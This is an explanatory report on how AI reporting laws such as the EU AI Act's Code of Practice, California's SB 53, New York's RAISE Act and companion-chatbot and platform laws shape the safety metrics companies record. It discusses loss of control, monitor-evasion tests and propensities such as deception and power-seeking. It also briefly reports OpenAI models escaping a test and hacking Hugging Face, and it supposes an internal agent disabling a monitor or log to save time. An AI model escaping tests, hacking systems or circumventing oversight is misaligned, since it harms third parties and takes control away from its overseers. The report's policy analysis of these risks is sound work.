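# How AI reporting laws shape the safety measurements companies make

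## The reporting laws and the kinds of safety measurement

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, to assess whether those models could cause large-scale harm and to report on it. A safety metric is any number or graded judgement that a company records to decide how risky a model is, such as a test score, an expert judgement or a count of incidents. The laws mostly leave the choice of metric to the company, but they determine which risks matter, which models are covered and who reads the results, and these decisions affect what a company measures.

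The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the four. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details, mainly in its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance with the Act's binding duties by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that it can fine a company merely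 for refusing a request for information.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the state laws. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and replaced with an amended version in March 2026. The amendments copied much of SB 53. They also removed two stronger provisions, a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, both described in the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amended act is chiefly a disclosure law. However, New York's regulator kept the power to write rules, including ones that add reporting requirements, which SB 53 does not give California's agency. The New York regulator could therefore one day prescribe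 a particular metric without new legislation.

| Law | Status | Start date | Companies and models covered | Recipient of reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; the Code of Practice is voluntary | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
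| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

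Illinois has enacted the third state law, SB 315, which is similar to the other two. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The compute and revenue thresholds

All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to pick out the models that matter. Compute is a stand-in for capability. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

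The EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, though the provider may contest the presumption and the Commission may designate models below that threshold. The state threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and SB 53 gives regulators no comparable power to designate models below it.

The states add a revenue test. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text of SB 53, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what every frontier developer must put in a transparency report: a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of these is a safety metric. Only large developers must add summaries of their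 catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Only they must publish a safety framework, and only they are subject to the civil penalty. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could therefore train a model past 10^26 operations without having to publish any measurement of its risks, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

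SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for doing tasks well. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. New York's law uses nearly the same words, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the work brings them within the law.

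Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify under these laws. New York's original act expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amended version dropped that provision, and SB 53 never had one. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 3 × 10^25 on a small one that learns from it. The large model clearly exceeds the compute threshold. It is debatable whether any of its compute counts toward the small model's total, even if the small model inherits much of the large one's ability.

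### Capable models below 10^26 operations

This became a practical problem in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some models that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high.

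The disclosure is relevant to SB 53 only if Anthropic counts what the statute counts, which it appears to do. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

What follows legally depends on which duties attach to the company and which to the model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one frontier model, or by starting to train one. That status belongs to the company, but most of the duties it brings reach only the company's frontier models:

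- The safety framework must apply to the large developer's frontier models.
- The summary of risks from internal use, which a large developer sends to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule, concerns its frontier models.
- The transparency report falls due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.
- The duty to report critical safety incidents covers frontier models. For other models the statute only encourages reports.

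The whistleblower provisions, by contrast, protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents at any frontier developer. They define the dangers in terms of "foundation models", a broader class with no compute threshold.

A hypothetical Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would fall below SB 53's compute threshold. If Anthropic had trained at least one model above the threshold, it would still be a frontier developer, and a safety employee alarmed by the smaller model could report concerns to the state's Attorney General with legal protection. But SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on the smaller model, assess the risks of using it internally or report an incident it caused. If Anthropic had never trained a model above the threshold, SB 53's duties would not apply to it.

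The gap may be smaller than it seems, because Kaplan wrote about most models, not all. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that, consistent with Kaplan's statement, Anthropic's most capable lines, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. If they did, SB 53 still covers the models most likely to be dangerous. Companies can also voluntarily publish safety results for their smaller models. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the models that California's misses, although Anthropic says it used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases and has not given a figure for each model.

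Still, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as developers get more ability out of each operation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have improved recent models more than added compute has. Outsiders will also struggle to tell which models are below the threshold. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, but after the disclosure he thought several of them were probably below it.

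SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would then have to act. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition covers it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition based on compute meets the first criterion well but, judging by what happened in December, meets the last one badly. The deadline for public input, 1 June 2026, had passed six months before Kaplan wrote, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

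The Center for Data Innovation had already called for changing the legal definition of frontier AI in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), which warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

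Kaplan's data show the problem with replacing compute with any other single measure of training. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories limit themselves based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers to use a capability score taken after training, together with tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and an estimate of how much AI has sped up AI research.

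A capability score would track danger more closely than compute does, but a developer learns it only after training, and a poorly run test produces a low score. If a low score also exempted the company from the law, the company would have an incentive to test poorly. It would be simpler to extend the reporting duties to every foundation model that a frontier developer trains, using wording already in the whistleblower provisions, though developers would then have to file paperwork for many models that pose little risk.

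California is moving beyond disclosure. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request came after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

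### Federal law and preemption

The United States has no federal statute equivalent to the state laws. The leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four co-sponsors from both parties on 23 July 2026. It would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The bill would close the revenue gap in SB 53 but keep the compute threshold that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below.

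The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The White House has also urged Congress to preempt state AI laws. A rival draft from Anthropic leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release. Days later the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The state laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

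### Five kinds of safety measurement

Companies that fall under these laws can measure quite different things and call all of them safety.

A content metric records how often a model produces or blocks prohibited output. An example is the share of test conversations about suicide in which a chatbot gives advice on self-harm.

The other kinds are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single danger, such as cyberattacks. Misuse capability is how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. To measure it, testers might switch off the model's refusals, give it hacking tools and count how many stages of a simulated network break-in it completes. This is a capability evaluation, a test of the most a model can do. Its result depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's full ability. Safeguard strength is how well the protections around the same model resist attack, measured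 for example by the hours skilled testers need to get past its refusals. Both are misuse metrics because both involve a person with bad intentions.

A propensity evaluation drops that assumption and tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers could give the model an ordinary programming task, leave a protected system within reach and record the share of runs in which it breaks in without being told to. Incident counts come from real use. A company might count how many times in a quarter its own AI agents accessed systems without permission.

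Kaplan's proposed test of whether a model can evade safety monitors is an important overlap between the categories. It measures a capability, but the threat is the model itself rather than a person using it. The results bear on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI model. They cannot show whether the model would use the ability, so a company would also want a propensity evaluation.

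### From legal definition to regulator

Reporting laws affect a company's safety measurements through a series of documents and decisions. The law defines a risk, and the company writes a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages severe risks. The company then runs tests based on the framework and uses the results in a report to the public or a regulator. Metrics can be added or dropped at each step.

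SB 53's requirements start with catastrophic risk, which includes mass harm from a model that evades its developer's control. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its models against them. The company chooses the tests. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage these risks. The developer summarizes the results in its transparency report and sends separate summaries on internal use to Cal OES.

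The Code of Practice gives companies more direction. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory identifies risks, writes scenarios for them, runs evaluations and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluations must cover both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and the methods can range from standard benchmarks to studies of how much a model helps human users. The company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and may base them on capabilities, propensities or estimates of harm. It sends the AI Office a Model Report before release, and the unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation.

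These rules could entrench the measurements that companies already know how to make, especially tests of misuse and counts of harmful content. They could also make room for assessments of alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developer intends) and loss of control. SB 53's list of framework topics supports either expectation. The second item concerns thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which a company can address with the biology and hacking tests it already runs. The tenth concerns risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. To address these risks properly, a company needs evidence of what its model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, but the statute does not require the propensity evaluations that would provide it.

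## The risks each law tells companies to assess

The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they define them differently. Some of the differences change what a company would need to measure.

### The four risks the Code always requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four "specified systemic risks". Signatories must assess all four for every covered model, however unlikely they think the risks are.

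Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the risk that a model enables an attack or an accident. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do. Because both phrases are comparative, the company has to estimate how much further someone would get with the model than without it, and a high score on virology questions is not enough to establish that.

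The definition of cyber offence uses the same two comparisons for large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Its examples include finding software vulnerabilities automatically and scaling up attacks. It again mentions malicious actors, so a model that started an attack on its own would fit more naturally under loss of control.

The Code defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes no human wrongdoer and no minimum amount of harm. Some of the sources of this risk that the Code lists are closer to abilities, such as self-replication and self-improvement. Others are tendencies, such as misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, which a company would miss if it ran only capability evaluations.

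Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model that tailored false messages to millions of voters would qualify, but a chatbot that encouraged one user to harm himself ordinarily would not.

### The search for other systemic risks

A signatory must also look beyond these four risks and list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to privacy, public mental health and non-human welfare. The company must also take account of serious incidents and near misses.

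It then narrows the list to systemic risks, which must have three characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

The requirement that a risk come from capabilities specific to the most advanced models excludes many risks. Models far behind the frontier can write hateful text, for example, so a company could reasonably conclude that hateful text doesn't meet the requirement. But the company would have a strong reason to keep a privacy risk on its list if a new model could identify anonymous people from scattered posts and older models could not.

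The company makes these judgements itself, and it has a reason to keep the list of risks short, because each one it adds requires more scenarios, more evaluations and another decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. The last group covers how a company sets up and releases a model and the conditions in which people use it. The table separates the entries that relate most directly to alignment and control, a division the appendix does not make.

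| Kind of source | Entries closest to alignment and control | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving; operating autonomously; self-reasoning, including knowing when it is under evaluation; evading human oversight; self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own environment; automating AI research | Cyber offence; weapons of mass destruction; serious infringement of fundamental rights; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning; processing several kinds of media; using tools; controlling physical systems |
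| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities in harmful ways; lawlessness; "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification or "power-seeking"; "colluding" with other AI | Hallucination and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; poor coordination or conflict with other AI |
| Affordances and other factors | Level of human oversight; vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model; lack of explainability; interactions with other AI | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; removable guardrails; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings; inappropriate use |

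Even the entry on theft is partly about alignment, because the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes a model copying itself out of secure storage.

Six of the ten propensities concern alignment, which gives a safety team good grounds for asking its employer to fund propensity evaluations. However, the entries are only "potential" sources that a company uses to identify risks, and it does not have to measure each one. For example, a company could address collusion in a paragraph of analysis without testing two models together.

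### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition covers developing, storing and using the model as well as deploying it, so the risk can arise before release.

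The harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 10,000 unrelated fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the losses would come to $2 billion, but each theft would probably be a separate incident, so the total would not count.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- **Weapons assistance:** providing expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
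- **Unsupervised cyberattack or crime:** carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- **Evading control:** escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's "expert-level" standard differs from the Code's. A model that turns complete beginners into competent laboratory technicians but cannot match an expert's advice could significantly lower the barriers to entry, which matters under the Code, and still fall short of the help that SB 53 describes. A company covered by both laws would want to compare people's performance with and without the model, and to compare the model's advice with an expert's.

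The clause on cyberattacks is narrow because it excludes attacks that a person supervises. If a hacker uses a model as an assistant and checks each step, the attack falls outside the clause even if it causes $2 billion in damage. The clause probably does cover a hacker who gives the model a target and leaves it to attack unsupervised. The legislature's findings mention "malicious uses and malfunctions" and AI-enabled hacking in general, but the binding definition is narrower. The most relevant capability evaluation for this clause is therefore one in which the model attacks a network alone.

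Another difficulty with the clause on crime is that murder and theft normally depend on the offender's intent, and SB 53 has no rule for applying intent to a model.

Evading control is the closest match to the Code's loss of control, and it requires neither a malicious person nor a crime. A developer can argue that a model that evades its control could not plausibly contribute to harm on the required scale, but a signatory of the Code cannot use that argument to leave out loss of control.

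Three exemptions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. To rely on it, a company has to compare its model's answers with textbooks, papers or web searches, not with a rival's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity by the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

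### Internal use and circumvented oversight

SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

This is the part of the law most directly about alignment. A model used inside an AI laboratory may write code, run experiments and have access to the systems that monitor it. It could disable a monitor simply to finish a legitimate task sooner.

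The developer decides how to examine the risk, but it must comply with the framework it publishes. A developer that promised to test every new model for attempts to evade monitoring would be legally required to do so, but it could instead promise only to "consider" the issue, which would commit it to very little.

The internal risk must also be catastrophic. If a coding agent switches off a log to save time, nobody dies and no property is lost. A cautious company would treat the episode as evidence of what a more capable model might do with wider access, but a less cautious one could treat it as an ordinary software fault.

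The Code also covers internal use. The framework it requires must take account of models that a company is developing or using, and the Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models. But the Code requires the full risk assessment at least before the company places a model on the market, with lighter evaluations earlier. SB 53 requires a framework whether or not the company releases a model.

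### Human misuse and the model's own conduct

| Entry | Source | Whose conduct it concerns | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Code | Mainly human misuse | Mentions malicious actors, though accidents also count |
| Cyber offence | Code | Mainly human misuse | Mentions malicious actors |
| Loss of control | Code | The model's own | People cannot direct, modify or stop the model |
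| Harmful manipulation | Code | Either | Does not specify who is behind the manipulation |
| Weapons assistance | SB 53 | Human misuse | The model assists someone |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or crime | SB 53 | Either | A person may start the attack but does not supervise it |
| Evading control | SB 53 | The model's own | The model escapes its developer or user |
| Circumventing oversight in internal use | SB 53, framework topic | The model's own | The model gets around its developer's checks |

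Three of the listed risks concern misuse, three concern the model's own conduct, and two could involve either. If companies measure misuse much more thoroughly than alignment, the laws' lists of risks alone do not explain why.

Ordinary harmful content hardly appears. The Code's four required risks do not include it. Illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising and false content all appear among the examples in Appendix 1.1, along with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but a company must assess them only if it decides that they are systemic. SB 53's definition has no equivalent entry. A company could therefore cover everything that SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk without recording a single content metric. (A test of whether a model refuses to help make a nerve agent is a misuse metric, even though it also counts refusals.)

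### How loss of control survived the drafting of the Code

The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code and let about 1,000 participants comment, according to Euronews (2025). The first draft, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. It described loss of control in a single line.

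The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list of risks to five. It renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and made automated AI research part of that risk. It also added examples of model behavior, including evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive".

The second draft also gave the drafters' criteria for choosing risks. These included whether companies could assess a risk with methods that existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether existing work had shown that aspects of the risk were measurable. Such criteria favour risks that companies already know how to test, so a law based on them might entrench familiar metrics. Loss of human oversight still stayed on the list of risks, and the final appendix does not include those two criteria.

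The third draft, in March 2025, restored the name "loss of control" and cut the required list to the present four risks. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), considered cyber offence concrete enough to measure but wanted the drafters to move the other three (weapons risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) to the optional list, at least until a review in two years. The company described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

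That part of the objection has looked weak since 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's argument about measurement is stronger. It said that without a scientific consensus, nobody could prove that they had assessed these risks properly, and large companies could produce results that were only "somewhat thematically related" to them. That could happen when a law requires companies to assess a risk that has no accepted test.

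In Hugging Face's view, smaller and open developers, which depend on collaborative and scientifically grounded methods, could not do even that, so the list would shut them out. But the drafting chairs said in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed making the assessment of harmful manipulation optional because that risk depends heavily on the product built around a model. It did not propose this for loss of control, and the drafters kept both risks mandatory.

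Unlike Hugging Face, civil society groups and legislators wanted a longer list, though some of them shared its doubts about speculative dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, complained that the first draft neglected well-evidenced harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

The dispute grew when the third draft moved discrimination to the optional list, a change that Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticised. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) made a similar complaint about bias and privacy. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), also opposed making it voluntary to assess child sexual abuse material and intimate images. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), some of the AI Act's negotiators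 told the Commission's vice-president for technology that they had never intended to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional.

The critics won a partial concession. The third draft listed these risks "for potential consideration", but under the final text signatories "will draw upon" them when compiling their lists. The final text did not add any of them to the four required risks. If the critics had fully succeeded, companies would probably now be reporting more measurements of discrimination and harmful content under the Code.

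The final Code is weaker on internal use than the second draft, which would have committed companies to assess systemic risks before deploying a model internally or externally. The final version ties the full assessment to placing a model on the market. This matters for loss of control because a model can evade oversight inside the laboratory that built it.

### The performance indicators that the drafters dropped

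The second draft also contained numerical key performance indicators, or KPIs. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* described them as preliminary examples. For the highest risk tier, the targets included the following:

- 80% of the evaluations in a Model Report would be state of the art.
- Independent or repeat testing would have reproduced 50% of the evaluations.
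- Engineers would spend, on average, 75% as many hours on elicitation as the company spent on its largest internal project unrelated to safety.

Another indicator, which applied regardless of tier, was that larger companies would devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research.

These numbers all measured the effort and quality of a company's testing, not how dangerous a model was. They applied to loss of control as much as to weapons or hacking.

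*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another industry paper in the German lobby register, argued that the KPIs "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. The industry had an obvious interest in avoiding targets, but the argument has some force. One KPI required 75% of a report's evaluations to show high validity, meaning that their results were accurate and held beyond the test itself. A company with seven evaluations out of ten that meet this standard would score 70% and miss the target. If it deleted one of the weaker three, it would score 78% and pass without having improved anything. An experimental test of deception would be an obvious one to delete.

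The KPI for research hours would have been harder to game in this way, and it might have supported the kind of work that alignment evaluation needs.

The drafters removed all the key performance indicators (KPIs) and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) says that KPIs should not be expected in the final version either. The drafters also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and make the measures hard to circumvent. They had 336 survey responses to the second draft, so one lobbying paper is unlikely to explain the whole change.

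The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl nevertheless found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, Euronews reported. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Industry pressure may well explain why the KPIs were dropped, but loss of control stayed on the list of risks companies must assess.

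### How SB 53 grew and shrank in 2025

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, the previous year and had asked a group of experts for advice. The group favoured transparency in its final report in June 2025, and in July Wiener added requirements to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents.

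The bill then lost one of its stronger provisions, a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, shortly before the legislature passed it, while OpenAI remained opposed.

The enacted findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The reporting is mandatory but not standardized, because each large developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. No required audit establishes which companies tested well.

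## Content-safety laws that require specific counts

The frontier laws barely cover ordinary harmful content, but laws written for companion chatbots and online platforms require AI companies to report figures on it.

### Crisis referrals under California's SB 243

SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, governs companion chatbots. These are AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notification referring the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline.

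From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires each operator to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year how many of these referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Operators must also describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The report may contain nothing else, and the office posts the data online. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* advises operators that they will need logs that can count referrals accurately, and may need new terms with their suppliers.

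The resulting count is hard to interpret. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations with each of two chatbots. The first operator detects 9,000 of these conversations and issues a referral in each, while the second detects only 3,000. The second operator reports fewer referrals, which a casual reader could mistake for a sign of a safer product. The count also grows with the number of users, and showing the hotline five times in one conversation may add five to it. Since the report doesn't include the number of users or conversations, readers can't convert the count into a rate.

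An earlier version of the bill would have required more revealing figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought the subject up, which would have measured the model's own conduct. A California Assembly committee analysis also describes a requirement for regular third-party audits with a published summary of the findings. Legislators dropped the audits and replaced both counts with the number of referrals.

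The final act still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although the report no longer includes the result. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the act gives no guidance on suitable methods. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, was among the groups that withdrew their support in the last days of the session. ArcaMax reports that critics particularly disliked the reporting provision, which starts in 2027.

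Other states have copied the requirement to count referrals anyway. Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Operators there must publish their referral numbers online instead of sending them to a state agency, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Oregon also requires operators to report how clinical best practice informs their response when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

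It is less clear which frontier developers will have to report these counts. One California Legislature analysis contrasted companion products such as Replika and Character.ai with general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. But SB 243 defines companion chatbots by their capabilities and exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT is used for much more than that, so it could well fall within the definition.

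### Moderation figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries, requires far more numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives companies a standard spreadsheet, which has been compulsory since July 2025. Depending on the type of service, a company must fill in:

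- how many notices of illegal content it received, and the median time it took to act on them
- how many times it removed, demoted or labelled content, or suspended an account, on its own initiative
- how many complaints users made about its decisions, and how many decisions it reversed
- the accuracy, precision and recall of its automated moderation systems

The company must sort its own-initiative measures into 15 main categories. One is self-harm, with separate lines for suicide, self-mutilation and content promoting eating disorders. The company may add sub-categories but not main categories. None of the 15 covers an AI model that deceives its developer or escapes the developer's control.

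Precision is the share of a system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of all prohibited items that it caught. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave harmless content alone. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 videos break a platform's rules, and a filter removes two of those and nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its accuracy is 99%, but its recall is 0.2%.

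*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first standardised reports from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but 0.15% recall. Facebook reported recall of 52%, and X reported 98.7%.

Each company writes its own rules, and recall depends on how thoroughly the company searches for content its filters missed, so X's filters are not necessarily better than Facebook's. The Commission's instructions require a company to justify its choice of indicator but do not provide a shared set of test items.

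The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* that people can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. Platforms must also file their individual decisions in a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues found that some companies' reported totals did not match it. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions under its terms of service, not counting advertisements, but the database held only about 170,000. Facebook's two totals were within 7% of each other.

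Appeals give another rough measure of error. Over two years, platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The error rate for all decisions is probably lower, since people mostly appeal when they think the platform got it wrong.

### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

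Chatbot companies already file these reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions that users build, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the DSA, from May to December 2025. Anthropic says the template is "not always suitable" for such a service, and OpenAI warns that its data may not be comparable with that of other services.

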